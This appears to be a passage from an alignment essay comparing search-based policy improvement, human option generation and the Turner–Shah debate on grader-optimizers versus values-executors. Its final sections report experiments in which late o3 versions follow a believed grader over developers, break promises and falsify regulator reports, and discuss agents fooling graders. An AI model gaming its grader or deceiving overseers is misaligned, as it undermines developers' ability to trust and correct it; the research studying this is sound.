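The selection rule was a handcrafted heuristic. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it nearly solves a problem much like the one behind the reward-tilted distribution. Write π(a) for a move's share of the visits, counting one extra visit for every legal move, and let

λ = c√N / (number of legal moves + N)

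The rule then picks the move with the highest Q(a) + λ π0(a)/π(a). Each visit to a move raises its share, which lowers this sum, so the search keeps evening out the sums of different moves. If they all reach the same level, α, then

π(a) = λ π0(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the shares add up to one. Grill and colleagues prove that this distribution maximizes the average value minus λ KL(π0, π), and that the visit shares track it.

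The formula again combines a prior with a value, but it isn't exponential, because the KL divergence takes the two distributions in the opposite order. Nadia's objective used KL(π, π0), which averages over plans from the new policy, while AlphaZero's search in effect uses KL(π0, π), which averages over moves from the prior. This penalty becomes infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to any move that the prior allows, so moves with low values lose probability more slowly than they would under the exponential formula.

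For example, suppose a player can choose between a quiet move with a prior of 99 percent and a value of 0.5, and a sacrifice with a prior of 1 percent and a value of 1. With c = 1, λ is about 0.1 after 100 simulations and about 0.01 after 10,000.

| Probability of the sacrifice | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 1% |
| AlphaZero's form | 80% | 98% |
| Exponential form | 60% | over 99.99% |

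In both forms, a longer search gives the values more influence and the prior less. But the difference between the forms matters to anyone who wants to infer a score from the policy. The usual implicit reward, λ log[π(a)/π0(a)], would make the sacrifice better than the quiet move by 0.60 in the first column and by 0.085 in the second, although the true difference is 0.5. It ranks the moves correctly but gets the size of the difference wrong. To recover the values, we have to use α − λ π0(a)/π(a) instead, which requires knowing what kind of penalty the search applies. Grill and colleagues show that an older search rule, UCT, corresponds to yet another penalty.

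The 80 percent figure also depends on both values being known in advance, but in practice the search has to visit a move to estimate its value. If an unvisited move starts with a value of 0, the selection rule will not try the sacrifice until the quiet move has had about 2,700 simulations. If the search runs fewer than that, the sacrifice gets no visits, and training makes the policy even less likely to propose it. The generator therefore influences the grading as well as being shaped by it. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy's probabilities so that unlikely moves are sometimes tried.

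This may be one way for a policy to keep a preference that the value output lacks, such as Leela's preference for quiet moves over winning sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues did not trace that preference to the training loop. But the loop trains the policy and value on different targets, and the policy's target depends partly on what earlier policies proposed.

Grill and colleagues also replaced the visit shares with the exact solution, which reflects a newly discovered value immediately, before more visits accumulate. The resulting program reliably outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, most clearly when it could run only a few simulations.

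### Grades that accumulate in the policy

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) redesigns the loop for searches that can't visit every move. It includes a small example of how such a search can make a policy worse. Three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Following the policy earns 0.2 on average. A search that examines the two most probable moves and takes the better one earns 0, because it never examines the third.

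Their algorithm, Gumbel MuZero, examines a random selection of moves drawn from the policy, so the third move sometimes gets a turn. They prove that, if the search evaluates moves correctly, the result is on average at least as good as following the policy. Gumbel MuZero then trains the policy toward

π(a) = π0(a) exp(σ(Q(a))) / Z

This is the reward-tilted distribution for a single move. σ can be any increasing function of the value. Danihelka and colleagues multiply the value by 50 plus the number of visits to the most visited move, so β is 1/66 if that move has 16 visits and 1/250 if it has 200. A move that the search didn't visit gets the policy's average value, so it counts as neither good nor bad. The new program matched the state of the art in Go, chess and Atari games, and did much better than its predecessors when planning with few simulations.

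The exponential form makes it easy to see what the policy retains from earlier rounds. Suppose that training reaches its target exactly every time. Each round multiplies a move's probability by another exponentiated value, so after several rounds the logarithm of its total change is

log[π(a)/πstart(a)] = Q₁(a)/β₁ + Q₂(a)/β₂ + … + a constant

Suppose two moves, A and B, start out equally likely, with β fixed at 0.1. In the first round, the search values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, so the odds in favor of A become e², or 7.4 to one. In the second round, the search finds a good reply to A and values A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. The odds fall to e, or 2.7 to one. The grader now scores B higher, but the generator still proposes A 73 percent of the time. After one more round at the new values, the moves are equally likely, and after another, B is more likely.

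A policy trained this way encodes a sum of past grades, while the value network gives the current one. If the grades never change, the sum ranks the moves in the same order as the grader, but the gaps between them grow with every round, as happened when Omar applied the same scores twice. The sum is an idealization, because real networks don't reach their targets exactly and what they learn in one position affects others.

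### How well the policy plays by itself

If training has transferred most of the search's strength to the policy, the policy should play well without searching. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested this on an AlphaZero-style program trained with limited computing power. The policy alone had an Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, of 1,658. With 100,000 simulations per move, the rating rose to 3,251. By the standard Elo formula, the policy alone would score about one point in 10,000 games against the full program. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, so most of the gain came from smaller searches.

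Larger networks play much better without search than smaller ones do. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela network called BT4. Using its policy alone, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Five wins against a strong amateur don't establish the grandmaster strength that the paper attributes to the network.

Some impressive results for chess without search come from a grader. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters that was rated 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. The network predicts a value, and the program chooses a move by comparing the values of the available moves. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that the same program was rated only 2299 in a tournament against engines. Ratings from different pools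 of players aren't directly comparable, but Ruoss and colleagues mention that bots may exploit weaknesses that people miss.

Search still adds a great deal of strength at the highest level of play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3444 for Leela with search and 3652 for Stockfish, a rival engine. A stronger network also helps when the engine uses search. Monroe and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that versions of Leela with their new network won several elite computer tournaments that included Stockfish.

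The policy is weak without search partly because its training made it good at proposing moves for a search, which is not quite the same as playing well. *Beyond Search-Imitation* observes that the training games came from players that searched. A policy playing without search makes different mistakes, which lead it to positions that were rare in training. The paper's remedy is to continue training on games the policy plays without search, with a reward for winning.

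### What comes to mind and what people choose

People can't evaluate every possible dinner either. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) propose that people use cached values to think of options and context-specific values to choose among them. A cached value is a stored average of how good something has been in the past, such as "steak is good". A context-specific value reflects the present situation, such as tonight's guest being a vegetarian. The two values roughly agree in most situations, so Morris and colleagues designed experiments in which they differ.

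In the first, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid foods that are moist, have seeds or need a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose something to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and how good it would be that night. The analysis covered 185 people.

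Of the foods that came to mind, 66 percent were above the midpoint for general liking and 13 percent were below. For suitability that night, 49 percent were above and 33 percent below. General liking predicted what came to mind more strongly than suitability did, with standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16. But general liking did not significantly predict which of those foods people chose. Of the chosen foods, 85 percent were above the midpoint for suitability and about 3 percent were below.

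The pattern was similar when people imagined cooking for a friend with the same restrictions. A third study, with 105 people, tested whether people think of what they eat often. How much people liked a food in general again best predicted whether it came to mind (0.34), ahead of how often they ate it (0.12) and its suitability (0.10).

In these studies, the researchers couldn't tell which foods people could have thought of but didn't, so they had to estimate each food's chance of coming to mind. The next studies used the months of the year, because everybody knows the full list. People first played 132 rounds of a game in which each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. The researchers then paid them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and emphasized that the points from the game had nothing to do with this question.

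Months that had been worth more points still came to mind more often. The effect appeared in three studies with 324, 373 and 326 people after exclusions, including a preregistered replication. It was small. Each extra point raised a month's odds of coming to mind by about 2 to 3 percent. Among the months that came to mind, old points had no detectable effect on which one people chose, but the third letter had a very strong effect.

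Two details complicate the account. The worst months also came to mind more often than middling ones, which suggests that people remember extremes. And in a larger study of 1,787 people, old points had an effect when the months had earned money but not when they had cost money. Morris and colleagues suggest that a tendency to recall extreme losses may have canceled the tendency to recall better months, or that only gains have this effect.

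When people were asked which meal they would *least* want someone to cook for them, liked foods came to mind more than six times as often as disliked foods did when people were asked which meal they would most want. If liking were only a label that people can search by, they should be able to search for disliked foods just as easily. A similar study with months found the same tendency, but the researchers call that result preliminary because only one of the two rounds of data was significant on its own.

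These results all rely on people remembering what they thought of a moment earlier. Morris and colleagues chose that method because asking people to think aloud might change what they think of. The evidence for the basic split is strong in the food studies and more modest in the better-controlled studies with months.

Morris and colleagues used simulations to show why this arrangement usually works better, even though it can seem wasteful to think of foods that the situation rules out. Their simulated agents had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in context took one unit, and performing it took 25. An agent that evaluated every action could act only once, while one that relied entirely on cached values could act 41 times but often chose badly. Unless the cached values were perfectly accurate, the agents that earned the most used them to pick 2 to 12 candidates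 and evaluated only those.

### Common options and good options

Other experiments suggest that what comes to mind has the form of a prior multiplied by a value. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked 100 people for the first number they thought of for everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Other people estimated the average or the ideal amount. Across 40 quantities, both the average and the ideal helped predict the first number, though the average was the stronger predictor. For 26 of them, the first number fell between the two.

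For a more exact test, they invented a hobby called "flubbing". About 400 people saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in a week, with a health grade for each amount. Half of them learned that flubbing was healthy and half that it was harmful. When asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind, those who had learned it was healthy gave an average of 60, and the others gave an average of 34. The two groups' estimates of the average amount differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes.

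A model that multiplied an amount's commonness by its goodness fit these answers better than one that added the two, although the additive model had two more adjustable parameters. An amount therefore had to be both fairly common and fairly good to have much chance of coming to mind. In a follow-up with 101 people, health information shifted the first number more than irrelevant information about altitude did, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

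The best-fitting model is close to a reward-tilted distribution. When flubbing was healthy, the goodness of any amount up to 80 minutes was an exponential function of the minutes plus a small constant, so 60 minutes had about a quarter of the weight of 80. But Bear and colleagues chose an exponential curve in advance for its suitable shape, so the fit is not evidence that the mind exponentiates rewards. They could still separate the prior from the reward because they set the frequencies and the health grades themselves and varied each independently.

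### Is value the cause?

Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind?*, doubt that value has a special role in determining what people think of. People naming crimes are likely to think of murder before jaywalking, although jaywalking is much less bad. Mills and Phillips suggest that people think of things that stand out on whichever features matter for the category, which for food include how good it tastes.

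The researchers asked 123 people to list members of seven categories, including zoo animals, jobs and vegetables, and asked other people to rate the members on many features. Animals came to mind more often if they were striking and less often if they were quiet. To measure how much each feature matters, the researchers gave another group 30 seconds to list as many members with that feature as they could. Features that made this easy also tended to predict what came to mind, with a correlation of 0.61 across all the categories. Mills and Phillips (2023), in *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces*, extended the finding to categories made up for the occasion and found that people had only partial control over what came to mind.

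This challenges the explanation of the food studies more than their result. Liked foods would still come to mind too often when people try to think of disliked ones, but because liking is central to how people represent food rather than because the mind ranks all options by value. The studies with months are harder to explain this way, since the months acquired their points in the laboratory. Still, 132 rounds of a game may have been enough to make points an important feature of a month.

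People can also adjust what they think about. Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, showed people an unfinished block puzzle and six pieces. Larger pieces were worth more if they fit, which people could check only by rotating them mentally. In some versions of the task, people thought first about the pieces that looked most valuable, but they started with the least valuable-looking ones when it was more useful to know which pieces to avoid. Since the puzzles were new, people could not have stored values for these pieces, and must have estimated them at a glance from features such as size. These rough estimates then determined which pieces people graded slowly and accurately.

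### Two rankings in one agent

Suppose Omar has the dental surgery from the first food study. Lentils are seeds, and the pie and the chicken need too much chewing, so he judges the omelette the best of his four dishes. His habits haven't changed, so each idea that comes to mind still has a 60 percent chance of being lentil stew and a 9.9 percent chance of being an omelette. If he lets three ideas come to mind and cooks the most suitable, he makes the omelette 27 percent of the time. If he waits for twenty ideas, he makes it 88 percent of the time.

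We can compute an implicit reward for Omar's first ideas, and it will rank the stew far above the omelette. That ranking contains information about what he values, since it reflects twenty years of enjoying some dishes more than others, much as Turner says reinforcement shapes what people think of. But when he chooses tonight, he ranks the omelette above the stew. We can also compute an implicit reward for his dinners, and it will rate the omelette much higher if he considers twenty ideas than if he considers three, although his habits and judgment are the same in both cases. The identity gives a score for each distribution, but Omar uses neither score when he compares his ideas.

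## Whether the equivalence answers the shard-theory claim

Omar uses one process to think of dishes and another to compare them. In 2022, Turner sketched an agent with the same two parts to show what a values-executor might look like inside. The sketch drew criticism because one of its parts is a function that scores plans.

### The diamond agent

The agent wants to make diamonds. It starts with the plan of doing nothing, uses a model of the world to predict what will happen, and scores the prediction with a function called diamondShard. It then draws five changes to the plan from a generative model. The agent keeps a change if it raises the score, and continues until the generative model offers no further improvement. As written, the code rescores the old plan after each change, so it would never accept one, but the comments make the intention clear. Turner called the code preliminary and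 thought it left a lot out.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was surprised because the agent looked to him like any other planner that chooses actions for their consequences. The only apparent purpose of generating changes was to find ones that diamondShard would score higher, so he did not see why the agent was not a grader-optimizer. Shah asked for a definition that would exclude the pseudocode but cover the systems Turner was warning against, such as those that might come from debate (a proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a judge). The definition also had to explain why only the systems it covered were likely to end in disaster.

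Turner replied that the agent uses diamondShard without aiming at it. A grader-optimizer plans around the grader's expected output, whereas a values-executor lets that output count for or against a plan. Turner compared this to gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Each step reduces a measure of error called the loss, but the whole process does not behave like one that finds the lowest possible loss. A small network can sometimes reach a lower loss by learning from a larger network than by training directly, which would be impossible if direct training found the minimum. Turner admitted that none of his attempts at a definition was good enough and that he had therefore relied on examples.

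Shah also asked what change would turn the pseudocode into a grader-optimizer. Turner first suggested replacing diamondShard, which uses the world model to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce, with a function that predicts what score a diamond grader will give. Shah pointed out that both versions choose plans using a prediction, and that the rest of the planner stays the same. The new agent would therefore search no harder for errors than the old one, and the outcome would depend entirely on how well the grader detected plans to trick it.

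Turner then corrected his answer and said that the generative model would have to change too. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because caring about different things has given them different experience to learn from. An agent reinforced for getting high grades would have learned tricks for getting them, so "study the grader's code" would come to mind easily, while an agent reinforced for making diamonds would seldom think of it. In Turner's view, a generator and a grader may be separate in theory, but we cannot choose them independently in a real agent.

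This seems to be Turner's best answer, and the identity does not conflict with it, because two agents with the same scores but different priors have different reward-tilted distributions. But as Shah noted, the answer also changes the subject. Turner's argument had been about how finished agents think. If safety depends on which plans an agent's history has taught it to think of, we need to compare histories instead.

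### Where the two or three plans come from

Shah had a related objection to the idea that real agents are safer because they consider only a few plans. Looking at two or three plans buys no safety until we ask how the agent generated them, since it presumably did not pick them at random. Shah went through the possible answers:

- The plans might resemble ones that people or AI systems have tried before, so we know how they tend to turn out. This would help for a while, but eventually people will want new plans.
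- They might come from a safe subset of plans, but then someone has to say what the subset is and why the agent stays inside it.
- The agent's values might select them, in which case we need to know that the developers instilled the right values.
- Nothing might select them very strongly, but then the agent is probably not very capable.

The pseudocode shows why the origin of the plans matters. Suppose a disastrous plan takes nine changes in a particular order, and each proposal has a one in ten chance of being the next change needed. The chance of proposing all nine in a row is one in a billion. But the diamond agent keeps every change that raises its score, so if each of the nine raises the score a little, the agent will reach the disastrous plan after about 90 proposals on average. The limit on how often a rare plan comes up assumed a fixed prior, but here each accepted change shifts what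 the agent is likely to propose next. Many disastrous plans may have no such path, but repeatedly choosing among five ideas can still amount to a powerful search.

Shah also considered replacing the generative model with a direct search for the input that maximizes the grader's output. He agreed that this would make the agent more likely to find a plan that fools the grader, but he attributed the danger to the change in which plans the agent considers, since its motive stays the same. Turner had also named such exhaustive searches as a cause of the optimizer's curse, separately from grader-optimization. The two disagreed mostly about whether the agent's motive adds a danger of its own.

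### Regularization toward a starting distribution

Another commenter proposed dropping the two categories and listing the features that make a planner safer. One was local search, which the commenter suggested describing as regularization, a penalty that keeps plans close to some starting distribution. Another was that plans come from learned heuristics, which may miss some ways of getting reward and so act as a second kind of regularization. These features vary by degree, and the commenter thought that talk of agents that "really care" made them harder to see.

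Turner agreed that people should reason more about mechanisms, but still saw a natural category. Grader-optimizers optimize plans to get high evaluations, whereas values-executors find highly rated plans as a side effect of how they think. Turner also doubted that a measure of distance was the right way to describe the difference, because a values-executor could come up with very surprising and impressive plans.

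That doubt is a strong objection to a penalty on plans that look unlike earlier ones, but a much weaker one to the KL penalty, which depends on probability. If an agent has two equally likely options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible plans. When it draws plans from its prior, almost every one will be new to it, yet the KL penalty is zero. So the regularization reading allows plenty of originality. It describes the diamond agent only loosely, though, because nothing in the pseudocode penalizes the agent for ending up far from where it started.

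The protection also depends on the prior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) finds that the common practice of penalizing a language model for departing from a base model that only predicts text may not keep a capable agent's behavior acceptable. Because the base model is uncertain, it must give some probability to actions that a trusted person would never take. Suppose a trusted cook would never serve undercooked kidney beans, which are poisonous. If the penalty were based on the cook's actual habits, it would be infinite for serving the beans. But a model that predicts the cook might give serving them a probability of one in a thousand in a kitchen unlike any in its training data. Serving them every time would then incur a penalty of only log 1000, or about 6.9, at β = 1, and a mistaken reward could easily outweigh that.

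A values-executor's starting distribution consists of its own learned habits of thought. Whether that distribution is trustworthy depends on what the agent learned to value, which may not be what its designer intended.

### The gap between designer and agent

Another objection was that shard theory only moves the conflict. Suppose a designer wants diamonds and builds an AI that pursues diamonds as a grader understands them. The AI may find plans that satisfy the grader's idea of a diamond but not the designer's. If the designer instead gets the AI to value diamonds directly, the AI pursues its own idea of a diamond, which can also differ from the designer's. The AI then seems to exploit nothing, but only because the description leaves out the designer.

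Shah gave a similar example. Suppose the mother in Turner's story tries to raise value-child, but her son comes to value doing challenging things that require hard work. He enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Or suppose a developer rewards an AI for thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, because those thoughts led to diamonds during training. The AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

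Turner replied that two agents can have different values without either one searching for the options they disagree about most. If a parent likes lattes and a child likes mochas, the child who orders a mocha is not looking for the drink that the parent most overrates or underrates. Turner granted that an AI with bad values would be dangerous, but he would not call the danger an optimizer's curse.

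Turner is right about the motive, but the statistical effect occurs without one. Suppose each plan's value to the designer is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent's value for the plan is the designer's value plus a second, independent draw from the same curve, which represents their difference in taste. If the agent picks its favorite of 1,000 plans, it will on average value that plan 2.3 more than the designer does, even though it never looked for disagreement. But the plan will also be worth an average of 2.3 to the designer, compared with 0 for a plan picked at random. When differences in taste follow a bell curve, searching harder widens the gap but still helps the designer. If they are heavy-tailed, the designer's benefit can disappear, as Kwa and colleagues showed for a grader's errors.

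In an exchange with Shah, a defender of Turner's position argued that grader-optimization requires developers to get two things right, while values-execution requires only one. Grader-optimization needs both an agent that cares about the grade and a grader that the agent can't exploit. Values-execution needs only an agent that cares about diamonds, because that agent will have its own reasons to check its plans for mistakes.

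Shah accepted this as a valid argument of its kind but thought both difficulties came from a deeper one, accurately evaluating the plans an AI produces. Developers who could do that well enough to instill exactly the right value might also be able to build a grader that the agent can't fool. He challenged the defender to describe a failure of a grader-optimizer that Shah couldn't match with a failure of a values-executor.

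The two ended with fairly similar views. The defender agreed that it was not obvious which design was more promising, but still preferred values-executors, because a grader-optimizer has an incentive to fool its grader even if it is built as intended. If forced to choose, Shah leaned toward grader-optimizers, because people don't yet know exactly what they want an AI to value, and a grader can give its highest scores to plans that help them find out.

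### Plans about what to think about

Value-child's protection depends partly on foreseeing which lines of thought would fool him. One of Turner's examples shows how this could work. Suppose a diamond-making AI considers simulating a hostile superintelligence to get ideas. If it ran the simulation, the superintelligence might persuade it that some terrible plan would produce a vast number of diamonds. But the AI hasn't yet been persuaded when it decides whether to run the simulation, and if it foresees being tricked, it predicts few diamonds and doesn't start. In Turner's notation, the AI rates thinking the plan through at −1, though its evaluation afterward would be the largest number the computer can store.

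Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the debate, similarly described how an agent can use its own fallible evaluator to judge the plan of searching widely and doing whatever the evaluator rates highest. A sensible evaluator will give that plan a low score. Hebbar imagined the evaluator as an approximation of some ideal set of values, which makes it clear what counts as an error. Turner thought that people need no such ideal, and that their judgments about how to think come from additional shards.

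The identity can describe an agent like this if we count thoughts as steps of the plan. The agent rarely starts the simulation, so sequences that include it have a low probability and, under a prior that gives all sequences equal probability, a low implicit reward. Yet the agent's grader would give a huge score at the end of such a sequence, so the implicit reward can't be the grader's output. The low implicit reward also doesn't explain why the agent avoids the simulation. The agent might foresee the trick, or it might never have learned to run simulations.

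This protection covers only the errors an agent foresees. Evaluation-child's mother may not know that her crush on the gym teacher affects her judgment, and value-child could have a similar blind spot about himself. Turner raised a related worry through an imagined critic, modeled on the researcher Nate Soares, who argued that as an AI gets smarter, it in effect considers more options, which brings the curse back. Turner answered that an AI that cares about diamonds would not want to become smarter in a way that left it deluding itself. The critic replied that the AI would then have its own alignment problem with its successors.

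Shah was not convinced that this favors values-executors. Many people would harm themselves if they could edit their own brains, so valuing the right things doesn't guarantee enough caution. A well-designed grader could also reject plans that involve looking for its errors or that make the planner much smarter without improving the grader. Shah also doubted that an agent can always tell when it is fooling itself. If the diamond agent finds a cheaper process that leaves more impurities in the stones, it has only its own concept of a diamond to judge whether they still count as diamonds.

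### When values become targets

Another objection to Turner's claim that values are not what planning maximizes is that people sometimes turn a value into a goal. One commenter imagined value-child spending a pandemic on a tropical island with his grandmother. His classes are recorded videos, his classmates are gone, and the sea and his grandmother's cakes distract him. The habits that made him work hard at school depended on situations that no longer occur. He could wait for new habits to form, but he could also notice that he cares about working hard, make it an explicit goal, and plan ways to avoid each new distraction.

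According to this commenter, a capable and reflective agent studies what its shards are for and then pursues that directly. Turner had called maximizing a shard a type error, and the commenter replied that the agent performs the type conversion. If the process goes wrong, a kind person might summarize "don't kill", "cheer people up" and "be a good friend" as utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total well-being, and become a well-meaning extremist. *Broad picture of human values* similarly finds the shard picture too rigid to be a complete account, because it makes a person's behavior a fairly shallow function of their shards. *Value Formation* describes a general-purpose search that takes a goal stated in terms of the agent's world model and looks for actions that achieve it. Some writers on this forum use "wrapper-mind" for an agent that permanently points such a search at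 one fixed goal.

Shard theory's founding essay compares most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat in how much they optimize. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a milder criticism in *ricraz's Shortform*. He thinks the idea would be more useful if it described how simple heuristics combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed parts of the mind.

Defenders of shard theory accepted some of this. One granted that many agents made of shards would end up maximizing expected utility, but considered this a weak claim, because the agent would have built the utility function to serve its existing values. Another asked how many children who start out kind abandon their friendships for an abstract principle. Someone who values time with their family is unlikely to start by spending years ranking every possible world.

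The equivalence between habits and scores matters most when an agent reflects on its own habits. An agent that works out what its habits favor is in effect applying the backward formula to itself. Its answer is ambiguous in the same way, because it depends on which part of its behavior the agent treats as a neutral baseline. If the agent then searches for plans that score well on that answer, it applies the same preference twice, which in effect lowers β. Value-child on the island benefits from this, because a moderate search for ways to work hard finds good ones. But an agent that searches without limit loses the protection it had when its values only influenced what came to mind. So a values-executor can turn itself into something close to a grader-optimizer, with its own summary of its values as the grader.

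### Whether the score describes something real

The identity would refute the claim that a values-executor makes choices no scoring rule could reproduce, at least for a fixed situation, but Turner did not make that claim. The identity shows only that the agent samples from a distribution tilted by scores, not that it picks the plan with the highest score. The agent does maximize the average score minus a penalty, but so does the wheel that Ines could spin to choose her first step.

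Philosophers have had a similar argument about utility. Representation theorems in decision theory show that if a person's preferences obey certain rules, we can describe the person as maximizing expected utility, with some set of probabilities and utilities. This doesn't establish that the person really has those probabilities and utilities, because the same preferences also fit another description, as the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000. Zynda multiplied each probability by 9 and added 1, so that the numbers run from 1 to 10 and no longer add up the way probabilities do. He then compensated by changing the decision rule to subtract the plain sum of the utilities from the weighted sum.

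Suppose a homeowner gives a flood a probability of 0.1. Without insurance, a flood has a utility of −100 and no flood has a utility of 0. With insurance, the utility is −12 either way. The expected utility is −10 without insurance and −12 with it, so the homeowner doesn't buy it. In Zynda's version, the flood has a weight of 1.9 and no flood has a weight of 9.1, and the rule gives −90 without insurance and −108 with it. These totals are nine times the originals, so the homeowner makes the same choice here and in every other case. The choices alone therefore can't show that the homeowner's degrees of belief add up to one.

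Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that we therefore can't learn what beliefs and desires are from representation theorems. Real people also break the rules that the theorems require. We learn even less from the identity. A person with circular preferences can't be described as maximizing expected utility, so if someone can be described this way, we at least know that their preferences are consistent. But nearly every policy has an implicit reward, so we learn nothing about how consistent or purposeful an agent is by finding one.

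Talk of preferences can be more than a summary of behavior. Franz Dietrich and Christian List argued in 2016 that economists should treat preferences and beliefs as real for the same reason that physicists treat electrons as real, which is that the best explanations of what we observe refer to them, even though nobody observes them directly. They also rejected the view that the real explanation must be about brain processes. By this standard, an implicit reward could describe a real feature of an agent if it explained what the agent does in situations that we did not use to calculate it, and Turner's shards have to meet the same standard.

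### Which level the claim is about

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the inputs and outputs and what steps it takes. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, two cash registers may both add prices, one in decimal and the other in binary, and either could be made of gears or transistors.

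The identity belongs to Marr's computational level, which covers what a system computes and why. It specifies which distribution the agent produces, but not why. Turner's claim is mainly about the algorithmic level, where the question is whether an agent looks for whatever makes a score high or has values that influence its thoughts as it plans. Finding a matching score can't refute that claim, just as two cash registers always giving the same totals can't show that both use binary.

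Shah's objection does apply at that level. The pseudocode already contains a score and uses it to accept or reject every change, so the objection doesn't depend on inventing one. Turner's example of a values-executor therefore fails to show the intended contrast. The Sokoban network, in which routes compete directly, is a better example, but the strength of a route works somewhat like a score, so the contrast may be a matter of degree.

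Turner's claim is also about robustness. Turner is right that an imperfect value can guide an agent safely when maximizing an imperfect grader's score would not. But the safety comes from the prior and from gentle selection, whether the scores are explicit or built into habits. The rest of Turner's claim is a prediction that agents with values will choose not to search too hard, and the equivalence is not evidence for or against that.

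### A test of what a model is trying to please

Two agents can make the same choices throughout training and still respond to different things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes some AI systems that seek reward for a whole episode (one complete run of a task) and others that seek it only for a single action. The two kinds typically behave the same, but the second might be less likely to try to take over. Telling such agents apart requires a change that affects only one of the motives.

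*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for language models. It defines reward-seeking as forming a picture of the grader and acting on what one believes the grader rewards. Models sometimes do this openly. For example, one prompt asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number, but also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. But a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down, and it may distrust what it reads in a prompt.

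The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a claim as true. Teaching a model a single fact about the grader would not have been enough. If it learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python code, and then began to write more of them, it might be pleasing the grader, or it might have concluded that users like them too.

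To separate these explanations, the researchers made the grader's preferences conflict with the developer's. For example, one copy of the model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions while the developer prefers ordinary loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the rate of list comprehensions in the first copy's code minus the rate in the second's. If the rates were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the developer's would have a negative gap.

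Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across three harmless features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions. Late versions often followed the grader even against the stated wishes of users or developers. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the gap stayed small and changed less, so training had not just made the model more obedient to everyone.

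The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The researchers taught one copy that the grader wanted the task completed no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. This made little difference to the early version's honesty but a large difference to the late version's.

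The researchers checked the measure on models with known dispositions. The open model gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points for list comprehensions, which rose to 86 after Redwood Research trained it to exploit flaws in its grading. A second model, which seemed to have absorbed the same kind of training less deeply, changed much less. The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly showed whom each copy had learned to please.

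An implicit reward can't provide this kind of evidence. Before the extra training, a model's behavior could come from wanting to please its grader or from wanting to do what its developers want, and its implicit reward is the same either way. The two motives lead to different behavior only when the model's beliefs about the grader change.

The experiment does not show that late versions of o3 are grader-optimizers in Turner's sense. A model would also count as reward-seeking if it pleased its grader only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. The test also does not distinguish a model that generates many plans and compares their expected grades from one that has simply learned to think of what graders like. But Turner told Shah in 2022 that developers would not end up with grader-optimizers, and the results make that harder to believe.

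### When training favors seeking reward

*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of when reinforcement learning should favor reasoning about reward over behavior that earns high reward without such reasoning. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

A calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a model can succeed at each type of task either through a habit that works only on that type or by working out what the grader rewards, which works on every type. At first it is 10,000 times as likely to use the habit. Training lasts for 120 rounds, and each round in which an approach earns reward multiplies its weight by 1.1. With only one type of task, both approaches gain equally, so the ratio never changes. With 12 types, each habit gains from only 10 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards gains from all 120. The extra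 110 rounds multiply its relative weight by about 36,000, so it ends up 3.6 times as likely as the habit on every type of task.

This calculation assumes that the rare approach gains from every round, although a model can learn from an approach only when it tries it. It also assumes that what the model learns in one type of task carries over completely to the others.

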